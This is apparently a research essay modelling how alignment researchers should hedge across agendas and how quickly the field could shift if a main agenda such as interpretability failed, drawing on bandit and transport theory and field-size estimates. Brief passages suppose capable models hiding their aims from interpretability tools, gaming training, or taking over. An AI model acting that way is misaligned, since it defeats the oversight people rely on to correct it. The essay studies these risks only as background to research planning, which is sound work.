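AI systems have made parts of experimental work easier, even when the work has no clear score. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at office hours where teams help researchers with their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. A researcher who moves from interpretability to scalable oversight can therefore ask AI agents for some of the help she used to need from colleagues, and have them write code and summarize papers. This should shorten the six months of retraining assumed earlier, though nobody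 has measured by how much. She still has to develop research taste in the new agenda.

AI agents have not made it much easier to move research effort into conceptual work. They can help with the mathematics of agent foundations, but few people in the field can judge whether a new definition is useful, and training more of them still takes years.

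## How moving costs change the best division of researchers

AI systems have not made every agenda quick to join, so a funder who divides researchers among agendas should consider how hard each one would be to join later, as well as how likely it is to work. An agenda that takes two years to learn may need people from the start, while one that anyone could join in a month can wait until the field needs it. This is an argument for hedging, which means keeping some researchers on an agenda that is less likely to work in case the main one fails. In a small model, the argument holds only under fairly narrow conditions.

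### One hundred researchers and two agendas

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two agendas, A and B. Exactly one agenda will work, and everyone agrees that A has a 70% chance of being the one. Halfway through the time available, conclusive evidence shows which agenda works, and everyone on the other one switches. Those who switch lose a share k of what they would have produced in the second half. If the field has five years in total, the second half lasts 2.5 years, so six months of retraining gives k = 0.2 and two years gives k = 0.8.

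Let x be the share of researchers who start on A, and let one unit be what all 100 produce in half the period. If A is right, those who started on it produce x in each half. Those who started on B produce nothing useful in the first half and (1 − x)(1 − k) in the second. Adding these up, and doing the same for B, gives

useful work if A is right = (1 − k) + x(1 + k)

useful work if B is right = (1 − k) + (1 − x)(1 + k).

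Suppose also that the value of the research is the square root of the useful work, so four times the work is worth only twice as much. This is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, since the first people on a problem tend to find the easiest results. The expected value is then

V = 0.7 × √(work if A is right) + 0.3 × √(work if B is right).

At the best split, moving one more person from A to B would gain as much in the cases where B is right as it would lose in the cases where A is right. This happens when the work done if A is right and the work done if B is right are in the ratio 0.7² to 0.3², or 49 to 9. These two amounts always add up to 3 − k, so the work done if A is right should be 49/58 of 3 − k. But it can't be more than 2, which is what 100 people on A produce over both halves. When k is below about 0.63, 49/58 of 3 − k is more than 2, so the funder does best to start everyone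 on A.

| Moving loss k | Start on A | Start on B | Gain over starting everyone on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 0.7 | 97 | 3 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 92 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 88 | 12 | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 9% |

In the five-year example, a hedge raises expected value only if retraining takes more than about 19 months. If the earlier guess of six months is roughly right, hedging against a move from interpretability to scalable oversight isn't worthwhile. A hedge on the learning-theoretic agenda could help, but the benefit is tiny unless researchers who move would lose nearly everything. Halving the retraining time, which would cut k from 0.8 to 0.4, would raise expected value by about 8%, compared with half a percent from the best hedge.

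The result depends heavily on how confident people are in A. If p is the chance that A is right, everyone should start on A as long as

k ≤ 1 − 2 × ((1 − p)/p)².

The threshold is 0.11 if p is 60%, and 0.88 if p is 80%. If p is below about 59%, some researchers should start on B even if moving is free. People who agree about how hard it is to retrain may therefore disagree about whether to hedge only because some give the favourite a 60% chance and others an 80% chance.

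### Why moving costs alone do not justify a hedge

If value simply equalled the amount of useful work, no hedge would pay at any k. Starting one more researcher on A instead of B would change expected work by

(0.7 − 0.3) × (1 + k) / 100,

which is positive and grows with k. Someone who starts on B avoids the moving loss if B is right, which has a 30% chance, but suffers it if A is right, which has a 70% chance. On its own, a high moving cost is therefore a reason to start more people on the favourite.

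Diminishing returns can reverse this. If B turns out to be right and movers lose most of their output, very little useful work gets done, so a few people who already know B make a large difference. The faster returns diminish, the larger the hedge should be. If value were the logarithm of work, so that every doubling added the same amount, a hedge would be worthwhile once k passed about 0.14, and at k = 1 the best split would be 70/30. If value were work to the power 0.75, so that returns diminished more slowly, the best split would be 97/3 even at k = 1.

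Any estimate of how fast returns diminish in alignment research is a guess, and the rate probably differs between agendas. If an agenda needs one theorem, a second group trying to prove it may add little, but if an agenda needs to check for a hundred kinds of misbehaviour, the hundredth researcher may be almost as useful as the first.

### When one researcher should move

An individual can use a simpler rule. Suppose a researcher produces a₁ a year on her present agenda and would produce a₂ a year on another after s years of retraining. Over the T years left, she produces a₁T if she stays and a₂(T − s) if she moves, so she should move if

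a₂/a₁ > T/(T − s).

If a researcher has five years left and must spend the first one retraining, the new agenda has to make her 1.25 times as productive for the move to break even. With two years left, it has to make her twice as productive. If her output rises steadily from zero during retraining instead of staying at zero, the two figures fall to 1.11 and 1.33.

A researcher's productivity here should include the chance that her agenda works, since excellent work on an agenda that fails may be worth little. The right-hand side of the rule equals 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.8, a researcher who would be equally good at A and B once trained should therefore stay on A until B is five times as likely to be right, when A's chance has fallen to one in six. Starting from 70/30, she would need evidence about 12 times as likely to appear if B is right as if A is right. At k = 0.2, she would need evidence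 only about three times as likely. One disappointing experiment might justify moving from interpretability to scalable oversight, but would rarely justify moving to the learning-theoretic agenda.

The rule assumes a year of work is equally valuable on either agenda. If hardly anyone works on agenda B, diminishing returns make a researcher's work more valuable there, so weaker evidence is enough to justify switching to it.

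### What a generalist is worth

A generalist is somewhat less productive than a specialist on any one agenda but loses little by moving. Suppose an agenda fails with probability q, and the news arrives halfway through as before. A specialist can expect to do this much useful work over the two halves:

2(1 − q) + q(1 − k).

A generalist who produces a fraction g of a specialist's output, and moves without any loss, can expect 2g(1 − q) + gq. The generalist does better if

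g > 1 − qk/(2 − q).

If the agenda has a 30% chance of failing and the moving cost k is 0.8, a generalist is the better choice only if their productivity relative to a specialist's, g, exceeds 0.86. At k = 0.2, g has to exceed 0.96, so a generalist has almost no advantage when agendas are close together. If the chance of failure is 50% and k is 0.8, a generalist who is 27% less productive than a specialist breaks even.

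Diminishing returns make generalists even more attractive, because they are most useful when the favoured agenda has failed and little useful work is being done. In the two-agenda model with k = 0.8 and the best split of 92 and 8, replacing one specialist with a generalist is worthwhile if g exceeds 0.73, and replacing all 100 is worthwhile if g exceeds 0.77.

But even generalists lose some output when they move, because they have to learn which results in the new agenda to trust and which experiments its researchers have already tried and abandoned. If they lose a fifth of their output after a move, the break-even g in the first example rises from 0.86 to 0.89. Funders would also have trouble recognizing a good generalist, because someone who has published a little in four agendas may have general skill or may have been unable to finish anything.

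### Choosing under uncertainty when moving is costly

The two-agenda model has one decision and one piece of new information. Real researchers choose repeatedly, and they learn about an agenda partly by working on it. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each period, a decision-maker picks one option, called an arm, collects its reward and learns something about it.

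Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that if switching is free and the options don't affect each other, the best strategy is always to pick the option with the highest Gittins index. An option's index depends only on that option and how much the decision-maker discounts the future. It is the fixed payment that would make her just willing to give up the option for good. Under these conditions, a funder could keep agendas ranked by index and put researchers on whichever one was at the top.

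Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that no index of this kind can always identify the best choice when there are switching costs, even if every switch costs the same. An index gives an option the same number whatever it is compared with. But how reluctant a researcher should be to leave an agenda depends on whether she might want to return, which depends on what she is leaving it for.

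Their proof ends with a numerical example that translates easily into research. A researcher is on an agenda with an 18% chance of working, and another has a 54% chance. One period of work on either agenda shows whether it works, and an agenda that works yields 1 in every later period. Moving costs 0.5, and each period counts half as much as the one before. If she moves at once, she can expect 0.58. If she stays one more period and moves only if her agenda fails, she can expect 0.59. Staying is slightly better, although the other agenda is three times as likely to work, because she delays the cost of moving and may avoid it. The margin is small and the discounting is extreme, but the example shows that a ranked list of agendas can mislead.

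According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits with Switching Costs*, Asawa and Teneketzis proposed a partial substitute for the index in 1996. It gives each project two numbers, one for continuing it and one for switching to it, and these determine some of the choices. A funder might similarly ask how good an agenda is for researchers already working on it and how good it is for those who would have to learn it.

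### What a few people on another agenda can reveal

In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) studied a harsher version of the problem, in which an opponent fixes the losses from every option in advance to make the player's task as hard as possible. They measured the player's regret, which is how much more she loses, including switching costs, than if she had stuck to the single best option throughout.

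If switching is free, regret over T rounds grows as the square root of T, whether the player sees the results of every option or only those she chooses. If each switch has a cost, regret still grows as the square root of T for a player who sees every result, but it grows as T to the power 2/3, apart from logarithmic factors, for a player who sees only the results of her own choices. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of roughly 100 instead of 32.

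The opponent makes the losses of all the options rise and fall together, with one option always slightly better. A player who stays with one option sees her losses change but can't tell whether her option is worse than the others or all of them are doing badly. She can only find out by switching, which adds to her losses. Alignment researchers can face a similar difficulty, as Soares did when MIRI's 2017 programme stalled.

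The two-agenda model assumes that evidence about B arrives however few people work on it. If the evidence comes only from people working on B, keeping some researchers there as a hedge is worth more than the table suggests, because their results also help the people on A decide whether to move. Dekel and colleagues' work supports this only loosely, since it deals with the worst case over many rounds, and a researcher with five years left may face only a handful of such choices.

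*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Chenyu Gan, 2026) settled the exact rate for a player who sees only her own results. The best earlier methods divided time into blocks and used one option throughout each block. Gan's method switches at most four times in a block, at random moments, and beats those methods by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. It gives the most weight to results from just before and just after a switch, when outside conditions have had the least time to change. It also briefly tries another option, more often after a bad result.

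Gan assumes a fixed cost per switch, however long the detour lasts. A researcher who needs six months to become productive in a new agenda would learn little from a two-week detour. A generalist, or a researcher with AI agents that can already use the new agenda's methods, could make better use of those two weeks.

### Waiting before a move

The rule for one researcher assumes that she knows how productive she would be on the new agenda. If she is unsure and will soon learn more, she may do better to wait. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) analyses the same problem for firms whose selling price moves unpredictably. A firm should enter a market only when the price is well above what would cover its running costs and the interest on its entry cost, and should leave only when the price is well below its running costs. Between these two prices, firms neither enter nor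 leave. Dixit found that the gap can be large even when entry costs are small.

The same logic applies to a researcher with five years left and a year of retraining. Suppose the new agenda will make her either twice as productive as she is now or only 0.7 times as productive, with equal chances, and another year will show which. On average she would be 1.35 times as productive, above the threshold of 1.25, so the rule tells her to move. Counting a year of her present work as 1, she can expect 5.4 if she moves now and 5 if she never moves. But if she waits a year and moves only if the news is good, she can expect

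1 + ½ × (3 × 2) + ½ × 4 = 6.

Waiting is better because a move is hard to undo. If she could move now, discover that the new agenda was worse, and go back after a year with her old skills intact, she could expect 6 that way too.

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that firms stay in business for long periods while losing money, which looks irrational until one counts the cost of re-entering the market. A researcher who stays on a disappointing agenda may be making the same calculation, or she may be fooling herself, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

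Waiting to see whether a new agenda succeeds helps a researcher only if someone else is working on it. If every interpretability researcher waits, nobody will find out. This is another reason to fund a few people to move first, since they bear the moving costs while their results help everyone else decide whether to follow.

### Moving part of the way

A whole field can also move gradually. *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) shows that when doubling the size of a trade quadruples its cost, an investor should close a fixed fraction of the gap between the current portfolio and a target in each period. By the same rule, if an agenda has 20 researchers, the target is 60 and the fraction is a quarter a year, it should have 30 researchers after one year and about 38 after two.

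The target is a weighted average of today's best portfolio and the ones the investor expects to be best later, with less weight on later dates. If the ideal number of people on an agenda is 60 this year but 20 in every later year, and today's ideal gets half the weight, the target is 40. A funder should therefore respond more strongly to reasons that will last than to brief excitement about a new technique.

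With fixed costs, or costs in proportion to the size of a trade, the best strategy includes periods with no trading, as in Dixit's work. One researcher's retraining is mostly a fixed cost, because learning a quarter of an agenda is not much use, so individuals should usually stay put until a complete move is worthwhile. For a field, the cost probably rises faster than the number of movers, because they all need the time of the same few experienced people. If forty newcomers arrived together, each would get much less of that time than if ten arrived each year for four years. A deadline favours moving sooner, though, because everyone who moves later has a higher k, and Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen's model doesn't include this effect because its investor has no final date.

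### Who should move

The best division also depends on which people go where. If one agenda has to shrink and another to grow, it sometimes takes less retraining to fill the growing agenda from a third one and send people from the shrinking agenda to replace them. Suppose the learning-theoretic agenda needs five more people and interpretability has five to spare. At two years of retraining each, a direct move takes ten researcher-years. But if five mathematically trained people in scalable oversight could retrain for the learning-theoretic agenda in a year each, and the interpretability researchers could take over their work after six months each, the total would be 7.5 researcher-years.

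Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) uses optimal transport to study how 2,094 high-energy physicists shifted their attention between 2000–2009 and 2015–2019. Over that time, the Large Hadron Collider found nothing beyond what existing theory predicted, while astrophysical experiments offered new opportunities. Gautheron sorted the vocabulary of 186,162 abstracts into 15 research areas and estimated how much attention physicists had moved from each area to every other. The share of attention going to dark matter doubled, mostly drawing attention away from neutrinos and the forces studied at the collider.

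He then calculated what each kind of move would have to cost to produce the pattern he observed, assuming that physicists as a group had minimized their total moving costs. He compared these costs with the knowledge gap between areas, measured by how few experts in one area were also experts in the other. The gap accounted for 58% of the variation in costs. Physicists therefore seem to have moved mainly where their knowledge was useful, as a planner trying to minimize retraining would have wanted.

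Gautheron infers the costs from behaviour, as Myers does with prices, so they also reflect what physicists enjoyed and what funders paid for. He also assumes that everyone in an area can move equally easily, though he acknowledges that the people best prepared to move will go first and that later movers will face higher costs. His sample leaves out physicists who left the field, who may have faced the highest costs.

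### Keeping a varied set of people

Among Gautheron's physicists, those whose expertise covered several areas changed their research more and were more likely to leave an area. Those with varied collaborators changed slightly more and were more likely to enter a new area, and collaborators mattered most for moves between distant areas. Physicists with large networks of collaborators changed less. Together, these factors explained only 17% of the differences between physicists. Varied expertise may not itself cause change, since curious people may both collect it and change subject often.

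If moving costs are high, a field can't count on producing experts when it needs them, so it should have people with varied knowledge in place beforehand. An organization can't avoid the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found through hiring, because it applies to young and very productive researchers too. But Gautheron warns that enforcing variety under stable conditions can put people in the wrong places, as happens in the two-agenda model when A turns out to be right and the hedgers have to move.

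Specialists can also rely on their collaborators for variety, which tempts them to work on whatever looks best and leave riskier alternatives to their peers. If everyone does this, nobody develops the alternatives. A funder can correct this by paying some researchers to work on them.

Entrants can partly replace a hedge. If movers lose everything (k = 1), but 45 new, fully trained researchers arrive halfway and all join the agenda that turned out to be right, no hedge is worthwhile, because the newcomers already supply enough work on B. Steering entrants has drawbacks, though, since Xiang and colleagues found that even PhD applicants face a penalty for changing subject. Newcomers to B would also need teachers, and without a hedge there might be none.

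### When the evidence is unclear

The model's most doubtful assumption is that conclusive evidence arrives halfway, since in alignment it may never arrive. Without any evidence, nobody moves, so the outcome is the same as if k were 1, and 16 of the 100 researchers should start on B no matter how easy retraining is.

The same thing happens in a weaker form if the evidence might not arrive. Suppose k is only 0.2. If the evidence is certain to arrive, everybody should start on A. If it has a 50% chance of arriving, about 11 people should start on B, which raises expected value by about 3%. Low retraining costs help only if researchers find out that they should move, so doubt about whether the evidence will arrive can justify a hedge between neighbouring agendas such as interpretability and scalable oversight, where moving costs alone would not.

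Evidence can also be misleading. If everyone on agenda A leaves because of a bad experiment, and a later one shows that A was right after all, they will have to retrain twice. Unless the evidence is very strong, a few people should stay on the agenda that seems to have failed, ideally those who would lose the most by moving.

### When a hedge is too small to work

The square root assigns an extremely high value to the first few people on an agenda, which may be wrong. Eight researchers might be too few to build the tools, review each other's work and cover the range of skills that an agenda needs. A funder with four unlikely agendas to cover instead of one would have even fewer researchers for each.

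Suppose that B produces nothing useful with fewer than 20 people. At k = 0.8, the funder should then put nobody on B, because a hedge of 18 or more people is worse than none even if they all work at full rate. At k = 1, a hedge of 20 is still better than none. So if agendas need a minimum number of people to work at all, funders should either meet that minimum or assign nobody, and should meet it only for agendas that would be nearly impossible to join later.

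A small group can still be worth having if it speeds up everyone else's retraining. Suppose that, if the field had to move, eight people already on B would cut the retraining time from two years to 18 months by teaching the others. If k would be 0.8 without them, having them on B raises expected value by about 4%, compared with 0.5% if they didn't speed up retraining. But eight people would be teaching 92 and, like the laser builder swamped by requests, might have little time for their own work. Written guides, shared code and recorded courses would let a small group teach more people.

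### When agendas fail together

The model also assumes that one of the two agendas will work. If there is some chance that neither will, the expected value of every split falls by that proportion, so the best split stays the same. But a third agenda that might work when A and B both fail becomes more attractive than it would seem from its overall chance of success alone.

A hedge is useful only if it works when the favourite agenda, A, fails. An agenda with a 30% chance of working, but almost only in cases where A also works, is a worse hedge than one with a 10% chance of working, all in cases where A fails. Interpretability and scalable oversight could fail for related reasons, for example if very capable models learned to hide their aims from every tool trained on weaker models. A theory of what it means for an agent to be aligned might also fail, but probably for different reasons.

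Agendas that share few methods are less likely to share a weakness, and they are also the hardest to move between. A funder whose researchers mostly work on interpretability therefore has two reasons to hedge with a distant agenda, such as the learning-theoretic agenda, before hedging with scalable oversight. Hedging with scalable oversight mainly guards against unclear evidence about whether interpretability is failing, so a good test of that would remove most of the need for it.

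## How fast alignment research could shift if a main agenda failed

If interpretability or scalable oversight failed, researchers would need time to notice, to find something better to work on, and to learn it. The formula k = s/T covers only the learning time. In past cases, noticing the failure and finding an alternative sometimes took much longer.

| Case | Time to detect failure | Time to move | Who moved | What carried over |
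| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image recognition, 2012 | One contest | One to two years for Oxford's group | Established groups and many new teams | Mathematics, programming, shared test data |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | 44 months | 37 months to a new priority | Its leaders and new hires; some researchers left | Little research skill |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | A little over a year | Under a year | The same team | Most skills, tools and colleagues |
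| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024 | No failure; the company closed the team | Two weeks for Jan Leike | Leaders to other companies, others within OpenAI | Nearly all of Leike's agenda |
| Anthropic's security drive, 2026 | No failure; the company listed its weaknesses | Weeks | About 150 product engineers | General engineering skill |
| Covid-19 research, 2020 | No failure; a new disease | Under five months | Often experienced scientists with new coauthors | Methods from their old subjects |
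| NIH calls for applications | No failure; the NIH chose the topics | Not measured | Scientists already close to the topic | Most of their expertise |
| AI agents on known misbehaviour, 2026 | Benchmarks existed already | Up to 48 hours per problem | Copies of one model | Everything except the benchmarks |

Only three of these groups had to find out that a method had failed, which took them anywhere from a single contest to 44 months. Vision researchers and the Google DeepMind team each had a test that produced a score, and another method scored better on the same test. MIRI had no such test and no better method to move to.

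The groups that moved quickly also changed their work less. Anthropic's engineers kept doing engineering and the Google DeepMind team kept studying language models, whereas MIRI's leaders went from mathematics and software to public argument. MIRI is the only slow case with a measured delay, and it differs from the fast cases in all of these ways at once, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed to its 81-month delay.

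### The size of the field

Technical AI safety, a somewhat wider field than alignment, had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at roughly 70 organizations in 2025 and was growing by about 21% a year. Both figures are rough because they are based on organizations' websites and guesses about which staff work on safety, and they miss university researchers who do safety work without calling it that. The growth rate also assumes that each organization has always had its current number of staff, which overstates the field's past size and understates its growth. A similar count for 2022 came to about 300 FTEs, which would mean growth of 26% a year, but the 2022 list included fewer organizations.

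At 21% annual growth, the field would have reached about 730 FTEs by autumn 2026, when Anthropic reassigned 100 or more staff. If most of them ended up in alignment, that one decision would have added nearly as many people as the whole field gains in a year.

Companies could move many more people into alignment by reassigning staff from other work. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five big AI companies, so most of the people who could move quickly work outside those teams.

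The same review estimates how many people work on each agenda, though each entry took only about two hours to write. Iterative alignment, which corrects a model's behaviour by training it on its outputs, has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Most of them are on companies' post-training teams, which the count of 600 largely leaves out. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has 10 to 50 FTEs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 FTEs for work on finding a network's internal algorithms and 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated 100 or more for evaluations of what models can do. Organizations that work mainly on agent foundations had fewer than ten people between them in 2025.

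These ranges overlap because one person can work on several agendas, but the agendas still differ in size by a factor of ten or more. The field could therefore adjust to the failure of unlearning much more easily than to the failure of iterative alignment.

### Growth or movement

The mix of safety research has already changed a great deal. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics by title and abstract. The mix of topics is a side result of the paper, which mainly argues that safety research neglects harm to Black communities.

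The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 by 2025, so agent foundations lost share of the total even though its output rose slightly, from about 6 papers to about 8. It would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep its share. Interpretability's share also fell, from 55.9% to 32.5%, while its papers rose from 19 to roughly 417. Work on attacking models, defending them and constraining what they do gained the most share, rising from 18% to 60% of papers.

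Each paper made up three percentage points of the 2020 total, so the starting shares are unreliable. Silva also did not count posts on internet forums, where researchers in agent foundations publish much of their work. But the figures show that a field can change its main focus within five years without anybody leaving the old agendas.

Paper counts don't show whether newcomers or researchers who moved from other work wrote the extra papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) addresses this question for computer science as a whole by tracking everyone who posted papers in the subject to arXiv. The number of active authors nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, growing about 19% a year, which is close to alignment's rate. About two-thirds of the 2025 authors were new since 2021, and more than half of the 2021 authors posted no computer science papers to arXiv in 2025.

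The newcomers wrote less, however. With each paper's credit divided among its authors, they averaged 0.33 papers each in 2025, compared with 0.99 for people active in both years. By this measure, newcomers and continuing authors each produced about 44% of the year's output, and people returning after a gap produced the rest. Some newcomers also had experience. In a group of 2024 entrants traced in DBLP, a database of computer science publications, more than two-fifths had already published formally in the field.

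If alignment behaves like computer science, new people could supply nearly half of its work within four years. That is a long time to wait for a replacement agenda, which is why researchers already in the field matter so much.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) found that computer scientists were most likely to move into AI research if they were in the middle range of both career length and professional standing. An alignment agenda recruiting from a failed one might therefore gain many mid-career researchers but few of the senior people who could lead it.

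### How newcomers learn

The best-documented way into the field is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about 12 weeks. In summer 2026, fellows received $15,000 for living expenses and $12,000 for compute, plus housing and meals. According to *Applying to MATS*, most fellows work on their own project, usually planned with their mentor in the early weeks, and present a poster on it before they leave. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, so the apprenticeship can last more than a year.

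Plenty of people are willing to do alignment research. About 2,200 applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme, which made around 120 offers. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, roughly as many people as the whole field employed in 2025.

MATS is also growing, from 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24 to about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It began running three programmes a year in 2026, and three rounds of 120 would take in 360 people annually. That is nearly three times the 126 people that 21% growth would add to a field of 600. Some fellows study policy, some already work in the field and some will leave it, so the two figures need not match, but they suggest that growth may speed up.

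MATS reports that 80% of graduates who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that about 10% have co-founded a company or non-profit in the area. In a 2024 survey, 49% of the 72 former fellows who replied had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, according to Richards. Only 46% of those asked replied, and people whose careers had gone well were probably more willing to reply.

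It is harder to find out how soon graduates lead research. MATS reports that 61% of the fellows in one 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety about five months afterwards. In a 2025 survey, 7 of the 10 respondents whose latest round was the winter one had published something since the programme, compared with 6 of 15 from the summer round, which had only just ended. Publishing a first paper within a year of arriving seems normal. The fastest graduates led organizations soon after the programme. The first round took place in the winter of 2021–22, and in 2023 former fellows co-founded Apollo Research to test AI systems for deception.

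Newcomers to a research field probably seldom become leaders in it within four years. *Behind the Paper Explosion* shows that in computer science generally, about nine in ten of the most productive researchers of 2025 had already been active in 2021, though productivity is not the same as leadership.

### A worked example

Suppose that an agenda with 180 of the field's 600 researchers fails, everyone accepts that it has, and the best replacement has 30 people. These sizes are close to the estimates for reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability, but suppose also that the move is harder than the one from reverse engineering to pragmatic interpretability was, and that anyone new to the replacement needs a year to become productive.

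At 21% growth, 126 people join the field in the first year. If all of them choose the replacement, it has received the 150 it lacks when

600 × (1.21ᵗ − 1) = 150,

which gives t = 1.17 years, or 14 months. The last of these people becomes productive a year later, so the replacement reaches 180 productive researchers about 26 months after the failure.

If half the incumbents (90 people) also retrain for a year, the entrants have to supply only 60. That many have arrived after six months, and the replacement is at full strength after 18. Changing one assumption at a time gives these delays, in months:

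| Assumption changed | Entrants alone | With half the incumbents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26 | 18 |
| Field grows 10% a year | 40 | 24 |
| Field grows 40% a year | 20 | 15 |
| Only half of entrants join the replacement | 38 | 23 |
| Everyone needs six months to become productive | 20 | 12 |
| Everyone needs two years to become productive | 38 | 30 |
| Replacement starts with 60 people | 23 | 15 |
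| 400 of the 600 researchers lose their agenda | 42 | 28 |

The row about entrants' choices is probably the most realistic, because nobody can order every newcomer to a single agenda and other agendas would go on recruiting. But the 21% is net growth, which leaves out entrants who replace people who leave. In computer science the inflow of authors was 57% larger than the net increase. If that held in alignment, about 198 people would join in the first year, and entrants alone could restore the 180 in about 21 months, although the agendas that lost people would then get no replacements.

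More or fewer incumbents could move than assumed. If all 180 moved, the replacement would have 210 productive people after one year, even without any entrants. But researchers largely choose their own subjects, even inside companies. The review quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he "very rarely" gets to have people work on anything. OpenAI has nevertheless closed and merged safety teams, so he may have more influence over stopping work than starting it.

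The date when the replacement reaches full strength also doesn't show how much work the field loses before then. Compared with 180 people working throughout, the field loses about 240 researcher-years if it relies on entrants, and about 165 if half the incumbents retrain. If those incumbents need only six months to retrain while entrants still need a year, the replacement still takes 18 months to reach full strength because it needs the entrants, but the loss drops to about 120 researcher-years.

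All of this assumes there are enough teachers. If each person on the replacement agenda can train one newcomer a year, the agenda grows from 30 people to 60, 120 and then 240, so it takes three years to pass 180. If each can train two, it takes two years, and the supply of newcomers matters about as much as the supply of teachers. MATS had about one fellow per mentor in summer 2026, down from three in 2023–24, so mentors could perhaps take more. But MATS mentors supervise for only a few months at a time, and some of the 30 would be recent arrivals.

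Teaching seems to affect who stays as well as who joins. Among people publishing in computer science for the first time, those who began with an established coauthor kept publishing for longer. That may be because good beginners find established coauthors more easily. But if supervision helps, an agenda that took in more people than it could supervise would also lose more of them.

### Set against forecasts of AI progress

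If an agenda failed beyond dispute at the end of 2026, its replacement would be at full strength between mid-2028 and early 2029 on the original assumptions. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists when the leaders of several big companies expected AI to do all AI research and development by itself. The dates range from mid-2027 to 2035, and OpenAI's is March 2028. The replacement would be ready a year or more after the earliest date, 3 to 11 months after OpenAI's, and about six years before the last.

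Company leaders have reasons to sound confident, but MIRI's staff, who have no product to sell, gave a median estimate in autumn 2023 of nine years until AGI, which points to 2032. On that estimate, a replacement agenda ready by early 2029 would have about three years to be useful.

The margin disappears if the failure takes a long time to detect. Counting again from the end of 2026, research would reach full strength between late 2029 and mid-2030 if detection took as long as it did for the Google DeepMind team, and in 2032 if it took as long as it did for MIRI. A search for a replacement as long as MIRI's would add another three years.

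One of the more careful public estimates of how likely such a failure is comes from *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the new executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. The director puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If they did, efforts to slow AI down would probably delay it by months or years, not decades, and the director thinks a delay of even four years is less likely than not.

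The post also gives a reason to take the last row of the table seriously. Its author sorts most current research into shaping how models generalize from their training, preventing harmful behaviour, and detecting misalignment, and argues that methods of the same kind are likely to fail together. For example, very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however researchers arranged the training. Far more than 180 people would then need other work. The director estimates that ARC has only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. ARC had about four researchers in 2025, so the assumption of 30 people on the replacement may be generous.

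There is a reasonable case against preparing for a main agenda to fail. The director concedes that existing methods could well be good enough in principle and still fail because developers apply them badly. On that view, a researcher does more good by improving the main agendas than by learning an alternative.

### What would shorten the delay

Testing for failure earlier would help most, because each month saved in detecting it shortens the total time to shift by a month, however long the later steps take. ARC's director thinks that if its approach is going to fail, the group has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because it has made a specific technical bet that evidence could contradict. Most other agendas make less specific claims.

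Researchers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an agenda has failed. One reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that existing methods already fail to align today's models, so it made no sense to ask whether they would keep working. The director replied that a method breaks down only when developers can no longer use it to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. Both positions are reasonable, but researchers would switch agendas at very different times depending on which one they held. A group could settle the question in advance by writing down which results, by which date, would make it stop. It might still find reasons to ignore those criteria, but outsiders would be able to see that it had done so.

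Small teams on alternative agendas save more time by training newcomers than by adding to the headcount. Starting with 60 people instead of 30 brings the date in the table forward by only three months. But if each member can train one newcomer a year, a team that starts with 60 passes 180 people after two years, while a team that starts with 30 takes three. Such teams could also do some of the thinking before a breakdown. ARC's director expects the period afterward to be chaotic, with people too busy responding to immediate threats to start ambitious projects from scratch.

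Paid retraining raises the number of incumbents who move. If three-quarters of them retrained instead of half, the replacement would reach 180 after about 14 months instead of 18. At the rates MATS paid in autumn 2026, $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for compute, a year for 90 people would cost about $14 million, before housing and mentors' time. Experienced researchers at companies earn far more than that stipend, so the total would be higher. Mentors' time would still be a limit, since incumbents need teaching too, though probably less than beginners do.

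Shared tools shorten retraining when the skills needed are mostly in software. Anthropic has publicly released its circuit-tracing tools and Petri, a program for auditing models' behaviour, and other researchers built OpenUnlearning, a common framework for removing knowledge from models. If such tools cut everyone's retraining time from a year to six months, the delays in the example would fall to 20 months with entrants alone and 12 with half the incumbents. The tools would help much less for someone moving to agent foundations, where the difficulty is mostly mathematical.
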